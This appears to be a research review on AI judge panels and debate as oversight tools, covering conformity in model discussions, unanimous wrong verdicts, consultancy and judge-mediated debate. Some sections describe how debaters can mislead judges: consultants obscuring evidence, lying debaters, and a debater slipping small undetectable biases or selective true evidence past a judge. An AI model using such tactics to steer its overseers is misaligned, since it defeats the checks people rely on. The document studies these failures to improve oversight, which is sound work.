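| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of discussion, then vote | 73.8% | 69.9% |

The individual models' average accuracy stayed nearly level from round to round, but discussion beat voting on some benchmarks, including medical questions. In the only benchmark that resembles an AI judge's work, models choose which of two responses people preferred. Llama scored 49.7% on it with a vote and 52.3% to 54.0% in the discussions without a central coordinator. That is weak evidence for discussion, since guessing would score 50%.

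### Designs meant to beat a vote

Discussion raises accuracy only if correct answers influence the judges more than wrong ones do. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version in which a model that had once given the correct answer could no longer change it. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3% instead of 50.0%. This method requires an answer key, so they also tested the majority answer as a substitute. In one version, a model whose answer matched the previous round's majority kept it. In another, each model adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Each version raised Qwen's average after two rounds from about 73% to about 76%, still just below the accuracy of a vote without discussion.

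Telling the models to value correctness doesn't seem to be enough to keep them from abandoning correct answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that promising each model a payoff for a correct answer did not significantly reduce switches from correct to incorrect answers, and in many cases there were more of them.

Other designs add something that favours the correct answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that weighting answers by confidence raises expected accuracy, provided that confidence correlates with correctness. It also recommends more varied first answers, which raise the starting chance of success but leave the discussion itself neutral. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models for discussion so that their private criticism of what they read tends to favour the correct answer. The proofs in both papers assume an advantage that a designer would have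 to create, and AI systems' confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are right.

The main result in favour of discussion among AI judges comes from Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They prove that discussion is more accurate than a vote on the first answers if, among other conditions, at least one judge starts from the right understanding of the task and the judges respond independently once that understanding is fixed. The first condition isn't met in cases like the vaccine claim, where every evaluator began with the same misreading. They acknowledge that the second may fail when judges copy one another. Their procedure also stops as soon as all the judges agree, so it can't overturn a unanimous first answer to a yes-or-no question.

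In their experiments, seven copies of a model discussed each item for up to ten rounds. Discussion beat the majority vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in 6 and tied in 1. With discussion, Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six datasets, by as much as 4.1 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.8 points on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, and Qwen did worse on four of six datasets. The evidence that discussion helps is much stronger for Gemini than it is in general. Over all 22 comparisons, the average gain was only about 0.3 points, while the reported uncertainty of a single score was usually between 2 and 4 points.

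Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that these results are compatible with those of Choi and colleagues. Discussion is neutral when the models are alike and weigh one another's answers equally, and it can help when one of them has a clearly better answer. Their system lets one model answer alone and consults another only if the first model's word probabilities indicate doubt. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that discussion brought larger gains where the first proposals left more room for improvement, and suggests that the supply of good proposals limits how much discussion can help. If so, discussion mostly picks out correct answers that some model already had and seldom creates new ones.

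More rounds of discussion do not reliably help. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) varied the number of rounds before a vote from one to ten and found that accuracy tended to fall slightly as rounds increased, while adding models tended to raise it slightly. Having every model draft an answer before any discussion improved results by up to 3.3%. It also avoids the problem in the vaccine case, where only the first speaker's answer was independent.

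### What discussion does to disagreement

When judges revise their answers after a discussion, some would have done so anyway if they had simply thought again. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated the two effects. They gave 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety to three copies of a model, which answered alone and then discussed for three rounds. In a control condition, which they call reflection, the same models reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. On 600 of the questions they continued for twelve rounds. They repeated all this with three small models:

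| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after discussion, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Two-to-one splits that became unanimous on the first majority's answer, as a share of those that became unanimous | 76% | 73% | 83% |
| Effective votes after twelve rounds of discussion | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
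| Effective votes after twelve rounds of reflection | 2.10 | 1.70 | 1.77 |

Llama's gain in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The other two models gained about a point, but the panel had to write twelve responses instead of three. The gain would have looked like about three points if Batra and colleagues had included questions with unreadable answers. Such answers counted as wrong and were most common in the first round, so including them would have put the vote at a disadvantage. Studies that don't check for this may overstate the benefit of discussion.

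The last two rows cover questions on which the models disagreed at first. The panels' effective number of votes fell to almost one. By the twelfth round, 94% to 99% of these panels were unanimous, compared with about 36% after reflection.

Unanimity therefore loses most of its value as a sign that a verdict is right. After three rounds, Qwen's panels were wrong on 10.8% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so about 90% of their wrong verdicts were unanimous. For Llama, the share was about 86%. An overseer who sends only divided verdicts to a person for review would miss most of the errors.

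Discussion also made wrong majorities harder to correct. When the first majority was wrong, Qwen's and Llama's panels ended unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time after discussion, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after reflection.

A majority's answer can usually win without having any special pull, so the 73% to 83% in the table doesn't prove that it has one. Suppose that in every round, each of three judges copies one of the three answers from the previous round at random. Of the two-to-one splits that become unanimous within three rounds, 73% would settle on the majority's answer, because it starts with more copies. Llama and Qwen are close to that figure, so random copying would be enough to explain their results, though the results don't show that the models copied at random.

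Batra and colleagues don't report how often a panel's final answer was one that no judge had given at the start. When a two-to-one split became unanimous, the final answer differed from the initial majority's in 24% of cases for Qwen, 27% for Llama and 17% for Gemma. These figures are upper limits on the share of those cases that ended in a new answer. The true share may be far lower, because the panel may have adopted the outvoted judge's answer instead, as it must have when the question had only two options. The limits don't apply to panels that began with three different answers, like the judges of the invoice, or to panels that began unanimous, like the vaccine evaluators.

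### When a wrong majority gives way

Stronger models may be better at resisting a wrong majority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles in which every player is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). Teams, usually of three models, had to work out each player's role from the players' statements. Each model first proposed a full solution alone. The team then discussed one player at a time, and each model could revise its answer for that player before the team moved on.

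Models that began a round in a correct majority were right at the end of it in over 97% of cases. Results varied widely for models that began in a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the correct role in 34.4% of such cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, did so in only 3.6%. Switches from a wrong majority to the correct answer were fairly rare overall, but in a statistical analysis they had the strongest positive association with a team's final accuracy, and the association was stronger on harder puzzles.

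These teams improved far more than the urn model would suggest. On four-player puzzles, the average model solved 35% before discussion and 77% after. On eight-player puzzles, it solved 23% before and 45% after. The teams often mixed strong and weak models, so the weak ones could learn from the strong ones, and the urn model's assumption of equal competence did not hold. Before discussion, the majority vote solved only 17% of the four-player puzzles, about half as many as the average model, which could happen if weak models outvoted a strong one.

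Part of the improvement may have come from going through the puzzle one player at a time, as the discussion made each model do, rather than from hearing the other models. Wu and colleagues ran no control in which models did this alone. Wrong majorities may also be harder to overturn when judges decide whether an essay is clear, because they can't check an argument against the players' statements as models can in a knights-and-knaves puzzle.

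Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the arguments. Models that followed highly rated arguments ended up correct more than 90% of the time, and models that didn't were usually correct less than 55% of the time. Some of this gap is expected, because a good argument in a logic puzzle usually leads to the right answer. But the results do suggest that weak models often failed to recognise the better argument.

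Teams of different strong models did slightly better on the puzzles than copies of one strong model, but in the fact-checking experiments, evaluators from three different developers did slightly worse than copies of one model. Ning and colleagues found that the mixed evaluators misled one another more often.

### Three explanations of a new unanimous answer

If a panel unanimously agrees on an answer that no judge gave at first, the judges may have combined their evidence, as they did with the invoice. Alternatively, one judge may have found the answer and persuaded the others, or the others may have conformed, adopting the answer only because another judge gave it.

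When judges choose between separate options, conformity can spread a new answer but can't introduce one, because some judge has to give it first. Conformity can introduce a new score, though. If one judge gives an essay 3 and another gives it 5, both may move to 4 just to reduce the disagreement, and the panel then reports a score that no judge chose on the merits.

How much an overseer should trust the new answer depends on which explanation is right. Three judges who have corrected one another's omissions have in effect checked the answer three times. If two judges have adopted the third's answer without checking it, the panel has little more than one opinion, and the transcript may look much the same. The overseer can tell the explanations apart by repeating the discussion with some of the messages changed. They predict different results:

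| Change to the discussion | Combined evidence | One persuasive judge | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out one judge's messages | New answer becomes rarer, whichever judge it is | New answer becomes rarer only without the persuasive judge | Effect depends on how many other judges still give the answer |
| Show answers without reasoning | New answer mostly disappears | New answer mostly disappears | New answer still spreads |
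| Show reasoning without final answers | New answer still appears | New answer still spreads | New answer spreads less |

Batra and colleagues ran versions of the last two tests on models that had read a disagreeing answer. In Qwen, seeing only the other models' answers typically multiplied the odds that it switched rather than kept its own answer by about 1.8, while seeing only their reasoning multiplied those odds by about 3.7. This suggests the models were responding to more than how many others disagreed. But the conclusion is usually obvious from the reasoning even without the final line, so this test can't fully separate persuasion from conformity.

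Another of their tests shows that the models were influenced by more than the content of an argument. When they told a model that another model's response was its own previous one, without changing the response's wording, the odds in favour of that response's answer rose by a factor of between 2.1 and 3.7, depending on the model. Another model's answer also had more influence on all three models when they described that other model as having a strong record on similar questions rather than a poor one.

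The judges' explanations are a poor guide to why they changed their answers. Batra and colleagues looked at cases where a model changed its answer after reading the others' messages, and forced the model to answer before it had written any reasoning. In 65% of Qwen's changes, 52% of Llama's and 49% of Gemma's, the forced answer already matched the model's new answer. After reflection, the figures were 22%, 35% and 13%. Much of the reasoning in a discussion may therefore justify a choice the model has already made.

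To use these tests, an overseer needs every message with its author and round, several answers from each judge before the discussion, and matching runs in which each judge reflects alone. For the vaccine claim, the overseer could ask the public evaluator the same question a few dozen times without the other judges. Its answers would show whether the panel reached a verdict this judge did not hold or returned to one it did.

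## Debate before a judge or a jury

In a discussion, the models that exchange arguments also vote. In judge-mediated debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a separate judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them.

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a bridge is safe, and has one copy of a model argue "safe" and another argue "unsafe". The model would say "unsafe" if asked alone. If the copy arguing "safe" argues better and wins, neither debater holds the verdict. If the judge also thought the bridge was unsafe before the debate, nobody involved held the winning answer at the start.

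The original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), lets each debater choose its own answer, and both may choose the same one. The debaters then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The paper fixed sides only in its experiments, which tested whether an honest debater could beat a liar. Many later experiments also assign sides. An argument for an assigned side doesn't show what the debater would answer if asked, so the overseer's reason for trusting the verdict has to come from the contest.

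### Why the truth should win

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can add, and can check whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes below a million. If a debater gives a false total, the opponent asks for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. For these to add up to the false total, at least one must be wrong, and the opponent says which. After about 20 halvings, one number is left, and the judge can check it. The liar has to defend a false statement at every step, which an honest debater never has to do.

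Most arguments are less tidy, and the claim holds only under certain conditions. If one debater is much more able than the other, it may tell lies that its opponent can't expose. The judge has to understand the final point of disagreement and be willing to give up a mistaken belief. Some questions also depend on many pieces of weak evidence and can't be reduced to one decisive point.

Exposing a lie may also take more computation than telling it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes formal debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computation is limited. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, deals with the related problem of dishonest arguments whose flaws are hard to find.

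In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. Accuracy was only 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, so making the liar commit to one answer accounted for much of the benefit. The debaters also couldn't lie about the pixels, whereas a debater who writes text can invent evidence.

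A debater that argues for a false answer is lying only if it believes the answer is false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore asked four models for their views on 145 moral and other contested questions before having them debate (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*). The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views, although another model rated their arguments against those views as better. This supports the idea that lying is a handicap, but a model would have the same advantage when defending a false answer that it believed.

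### When one model argues alone

In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline for debate. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time.

In a consultancy, no opponent points out what the consultant has left out. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that many of the judges' errors in human consultancies occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

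Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with assigned consultancy on nine tasks, using language models as judges. Debate did better on all nine. It also did better than unaided judges on tasks where the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, it had little or no advantage over unaided judges.

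In a version called open consultancy, the consultant chose which answer to defend. The judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen the right answer or a wrong one, so their verdicts largely repeated its opinion. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judges were much better at catching wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### What 507 people concluded

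Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed debates to both people and language models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about developments such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. The 507 human participants chose a statement before and after reading a debate or questioning a consultant. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

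| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Debate, then deliberation among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then deliberation with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

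Only the gains from ordinary debate and both kinds of voting were statistically significant. After a debate, 19 of 92 people switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4 switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 of 80 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Yet consultancy raised people's average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

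The people who switched to a false statement probably gave verdicts that nobody involved had held at the start. They had first chosen the true statement, and Claude Opus 4.5 probably would have too, although Carro and colleagues did not report the debaters' own answers. If so, such verdicts were about five times as common after consultancy as after debate.

The 57.6% figure is not high in itself, because guessing would give 50%. If all 92 people had guessed, they would have done at least this well about 9% of the time. The debates clearly helped people who had been doing worse than chance, but an overseer couldn't rely on one such judge.

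Majority voting improved accuracy further. The researchers afterwards put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, so most of the improvement can't have come from persuasion within the groups. In the three experiments that supplied these people, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Three independent judges who were each right 59% of the time would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% observed. Deliberation made people more confident but no more accurate.

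### Language models as judges

The language models started with a different problem, because they already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which the instructions gave each judge a general belief about the topic, true in half of the cases and false in the other half. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate:

| Judge | No belief assigned | Belief assigned |
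|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 44.2% → 39.8% |

When no belief was assigned, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma's verdicts depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the case for the true statement came first, and 27.3% when it came second.

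With assigned beliefs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly. For Claude Sonnet 4, the debate tended to reinforce the assigned belief. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges assigned a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those assigned a false one. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some of them may have been playing a role rather than resisting an argument.

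The researchers then tested panels of three and seven judges with assigned beliefs:

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of Claude, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| 7 copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
| 3 copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| 7 copies, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| 3 copies, deliberation | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
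| 7 copies, deliberation | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 copies, required to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 varied judges, deliberation | 59.8% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 varied judges, deliberation | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

No procedure significantly improved accuracy from start to finish, although the deliberation stage alone raised the accuracy of the panels of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. Requiring three copies of Claude to agree made them significantly less accurate.

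The design partly explains why voting helped so little. In half the panels, most judges held a false belief. Three-judge votes were right 95.5% of the time when the majority held the true belief and 12.1% when it held the false one, which averages near 50%. Half the human groups also had a mistaken majority, but the accuracy of their votes rose from 19.4% to 41.7% because more of their members changed their minds.

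These panels also returned verdicts that their judges would have rejected without the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 85.3% of the time when it had no assigned belief, while three-judge panels with a mistaken majority chose the false one 87.9% of the time. So on at least 73% of the debates, a panel of three copies of Claude chose a statement that Claude would otherwise have called false.

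### Minority judges in uniform and varied panels

Deliberation moved judges towards the majority. In panels of three Claude copies, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

Whether a minority judge gave way also depended on which belief it had and on the make-up of the panel:

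| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief who switched | Minority judges with the false belief who switched |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges with the true belief were more confident, yet they gave up correct answers more often than judges with the false belief adopted them. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may sometimes be more persuasive, which would challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is weak because the difference was not statistically significant. Deliberation also doesn't test the claim directly, since it has no debater whose task is to expose errors.

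The varied panels showed the opposite pattern, and for seven judges the difference from uniform panels was statistically significant. These panels combined different models with different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Their judges also held the false beliefs less firmly, so some may have returned more readily to facts their models had already learned. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that variety would help as much against errors the models had learned in training.

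### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Debate worked much better in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, has the proposer but no critic.

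They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The gains over consultancy were:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
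| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first three gains were statistically significant, although the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In these three pairings, the judges' acceptance rate for incorrect solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. This is especially useful in training, where accepting an incorrect solution rewards the model for producing it.

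Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections for itself. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it had checked the solution in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it had done so in only 16% to 31%. The evidence covers only five pairings, so the two conditions are plausible but not established.

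In the successful pairings, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's verdict, which the critic had given freely. Later rebuttals made almost no difference, so a single criticism would have been enough.

Two differences could explain the contrast with the language-model judges in Carro and colleagues. First, a judge can test a program on an example or try a proposed rule on a puzzle, but a judge without access to sources has only its memory and the quality of the arguments to decide whether a reactor produced fusion energy. Second, assigning sides guarantees that one debater argues for the false statement, whereas a critic who is free to agree objects only when it sees a fault.

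The judges of code and logic also had more room to improve. Gemini 3 Flash alone could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, and Opus 4.5 only 28.8%, while the larger models in the other study answered at least 84% of the questions correctly when they weren't assigned a belief. The studies also use different baselines. One compares debate with consultancy, and the other compares it mainly with the judge's own earlier answer. Debate can beat consultancy without improving on the judge's unaided answer. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

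### A jury that agrees for different reasons

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for judges who cling to their existing beliefs. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) describe a system that evaluates language models using advocates, a judge and an optional jury.

A jury's votes must be combined after the debate, so its majorities can be inconsistent. Suppose the debater for "unsafe" argues that the bridge has a corroded cable, a cracked bearing and a sinking pier, and that any one of these would make it unsafe. Three jurors each accept a different argument and reject the other two. All three vote "unsafe", although the jury would reject each argument by two votes to one.

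The model from the tax example, with jurors who are right 80% of the time and even odds on each fault, shows how far the overseer should trust this verdict. One vote for a fault and two against leave it with a probability of 0.2, so the probability that at least one fault is real is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

The unanimous verdict is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If all three jurors had accepted the corroded cable argument and rejected the other two, the probability that the verdict is right would be above 0.98, but the overseer would see the same three votes.

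The judges in Carro and colleagues' study reported only a statement and their confidence in it, so their votes don't show how often they agreed for different reasons. An overseer can find this out by asking each juror, before any deliberation, which arguments it accepts and which of those would be enough on its own to support its verdict. Asking doesn't remove the errors jurors share because they all read the same transcript. If a debater has left out a decisive fact, adding jurors won't supply it, but a separate debate might.

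### A correct verdict that conveys something else

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a debate can reach the right verdict while the choice and framing of evidence serve another purpose. Suppose the judge correctly finds that the bridge is unsafe, but the winning debater has chosen its evidence to suggest that the owner neglected maintenance. It describes rust and missed inspections at length and leaves out an equally serious design fault. Every statement is true, but the overseer also concludes that the owner was negligent, which nobody debated.

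Their mathematical model covers a narrower case. In each round, a debater reports the probability of the next step in a computation, and an opponent can challenge reports that are too far off. The debater also knows a hidden fact, coded as Q = 1 or Q = −1, and adds a small amount ΔQ to every honest estimate. If Δ is small enough, the opponent has no grounds for a challenge and the debater's chance of winning barely changes. But over T rounds, the information that the debate reveals about Q grows at least in proportion to

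h × min(1, Δ²T)

where h is the initial uncertainty about Q. Many small biases, each of them acceptable, can therefore add up to a clear signal.

These numbers limit what the theorem proves about ordinary debates. Even for the least sensitive computations it covers, Δ must be below 1/2,400 to be safe from challenge, and Δ²T then reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The formula also measures how much the debate reveals, not whether it misleads. For example, if neglect did cause the damage, the judge has learned something true. The worry about false impressions rests on the bridge example and other research into selective evidence, not on the theorem.

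Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the average of many reports, because a steady bias shows up there even when each report passes. With a long enough run of reports, a debater with such a bias wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest one with a correct claim still wins with probability at least 3/5. This method requires the judge to do more checking. A debate in ordinary language has no such average, so an overseer who comes away believing that the owner neglected the bridge should hold a separate debate on that question.

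## Group belief, split panels and what to report

A company that says "our panel found the answer accurate, complete and clear" talks as if the panel had an opinion. In the tax example, no model marked the answer as all three. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can hold a judgment that all its members reject, and their dispute bears on how much consistency an overseer can expect from a panel.

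### What makes a group an agent

Philip Pettit and Christian List think that some groups can hold a judgment that none of their members holds. They discuss cases like that of the workers who all oppose giving up a pay rise, although a majority accepts each reason for giving it up. In such cases, they argue, a group that follows its members' votes on every question will hold contradictory views, so to be consistent it has to overrule them on at least one question.

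In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that a group with declared purposes has to choose consistency. Once it does, nobody can work out its judgment on a question just by counting the members' opinions on that question. He concludes that such a group is a subject with intentions of its own.

*Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* (Rich and Knowlton, 2025) summarises the conditions a group must meet to count as an agent in this sense. The group must have goals, and its beliefs, plans and actions must fit together reasonably well. It must also keep its beliefs over time unless it has a reason to change them, and remain the same group when some members leave and others join. List (2021) counts corporations, courts and states among such agents.

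The opposing view is that a group's judgment is only the output of a procedure. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, a study of American courts, describes the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's version. On his account, each member of a committee intends to support whichever option wins the vote. When the committee acts, its members are carrying out their own ordinary intentions, and "the committee decided" is a convenient way of saying so. List and Pettit themselves explain markets and electorates by what individual investors and voters do, and Ludwig extends the same kind of explanation to committees and courts. For Ludwig, a committee's reasons needn't form a coherent whole, because its mind may be "quite empty except for a handful of thoughts".

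Other critics doubt that groups can reason as individuals do. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) point out that in cases like the workers', a group can reach coherent reasons or coherent outcomes by voting, but not both, whereas an ideally rational person could have both. Szigeti (2014) describes reasoning as an activity in which thinkers monitor and control their own thought processes, and argues that groups are not agents of this kind.

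Most AI panels don't meet Pettit and List's own conditions, so on these panels the two camps should agree. A typical system sends an item to the judges, combines their answers and starts afresh with the next item. Suppose a panel fails one answer on Monday for leaving out a filing deadline, and on Tuesday passes another answer with the same omission. A court would have to explain how the cases differ or overrule its earlier decision, but the panel's software never compares the two verdicts. Premise-based voting makes the verdict on each item consistent with the panel's findings on the criteria, but not with its verdicts on earlier items.

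The panel also has no goals apart from those of the company that runs it. Its views can change abruptly when its members change. In the essay panel, replacing Llama with Claude Sonnet would lower the mean score by 73 points.

A designer could make a panel more like an agent by storing its rulings, showing the relevant ones to the judges and holding another vote whenever a new ruling conflicts with an old one. An overseer would then have some reason to predict new verdicts from old ones. But early mistakes would influence later cases, and the panel's verdict would sometimes have to contradict what its judges now think.

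For an ordinary panel, "the panel found" is best read as shorthand for a set of votes and a rule. If no judge supports a pass, the people who chose the rule are responsible for it. The pass may still be correct. In the tax example, the probability of that is 0.512 for an overseer who sees the marks and 0.02 for one who sees only three rejections, and neither figure depends on whether the panel believes anything.

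### How later courts treat split reasoning

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* turns the philosophical dispute into an empirical test. Its cases have this pattern, simplified here to three judges:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason A applies | yes | no | no |
| Reason B applies | no | yes | no |
| The holding is correct | yes | yes | no |

A majority of judges can support a holding, the legal conclusion that later courts may follow, while only a minority supports each reason for it. In the 1949 case known as *Tidewater*, five US Supreme Court justices upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C., sue people from the states in federal court, but they split into two groups that disagreed about why the law was valid.

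The study assumes that later judges who regard the Court as a rational agent will credit it with a reason for its holding and give the reason and the holding equal authority. It also assumes that judges who regard the Court as a collection of votes will give more authority to the holding, because it won a majority.

The researchers read 146 decisions that an earlier scholar had classified as discursive dilemmas and found five with this pattern. They added others that OpenAI's o3 model found in public databases and that they checked by hand. Fourteen cases had usable citations. A second model, GPT-5, classified each later reference to a holding or reason as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers dropped the neutral references and averaged the rest.

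Later judges treated the holding more favourably than the main winning opinion's reason in nine cases and less favourably in three, with two ties. They treated it more favourably than the other winning opinion's reason in eleven cases and less favourably in two, with one tie. Both differences were statistically significant but small, with medians of 0.034 and 0.030. If a positive reference counts as 1 and a negative one as −1, a difference of 0.034 means the share of positive references was less than two percentage points higher. The holding beat both reasons in only seven of the fourteen cases, and a joint test was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.073).

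The study concludes that lawyers treat the Court as its individual members and not as a group mind. That is more than the results can support, even apart from the small sample. When a decision has no majority opinion, American courts follow only the points on which a majority of the justices clearly agreed. A judge who thought of the Court as a single agent would still have to apply that doctrine and give less weight to the minority's reasons. A single agent can also be sure of a conclusion without having settled on a reason for it, as people often are.

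The study does describe a practical problem that any panel could create. Legal scholars have found that such decisions confuse later courts. After *Tidewater*, some courts followed the votes on the reasons and others followed the outcome. Even a unanimous result doesn't prevent this confusion. In *Burnham v. Superior Court* (1990), all the justices agreed on the result but not on the reasons, like the jurors who each find the bridge unsafe because of a different fault.

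Rich and Knowlton think courts handle the problem fairly well because they publish the judges' votes on each ground as well as on the outcome. In an example they take from Kornhauser and Sager, a convicted defendant appeals on two grounds. One judge finds that the police coerced the confession, another finds that the court chose the jury improperly, and a third finds neither. The defendant wins the appeal by two votes to one, although a majority rejects each ground. The vote on the outcome settles this defendant's case, while the votes on the two grounds can guide later cases about confessions and juries.

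Rich and Knowlton accept that the majorities contradict one another, but a court that publishes both doesn't have to discard either result. They also think courts probably are group agents, so people on either side of the philosophical dispute can support the practice. An AI panel could do the same, using the overall vote to decide whether to release an answer and the marks on each criterion to tell the developer what to repair. The designer would have to say in advance which votes govern which decision, or users could become as confused as the courts were after *Tidewater*.

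### Judges who flag conflicting evidence

A panel can lose useful information even when it votes on only one question. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied fact-checking judges who could answer that the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The dataset's label was "conflicting", but the panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

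The panel consisted of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, and decided by majority vote. It gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of 150 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting. Xu had complete votes for 27 of these. The judges were unanimous on 14, and on the other 13 two judges outvoted a third who had declined to take a side. Xu counts these 13 as failures of aggregation, because one judge had noticed the conflict and the vote discarded that judgment.

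Xu also tried a rule that allows a one-sided verdict only if no judge answers "conflicting":

| | Majority vote | No judge flags conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting claims given a one-sided verdict | 28 of 150 | 15 of 150 |
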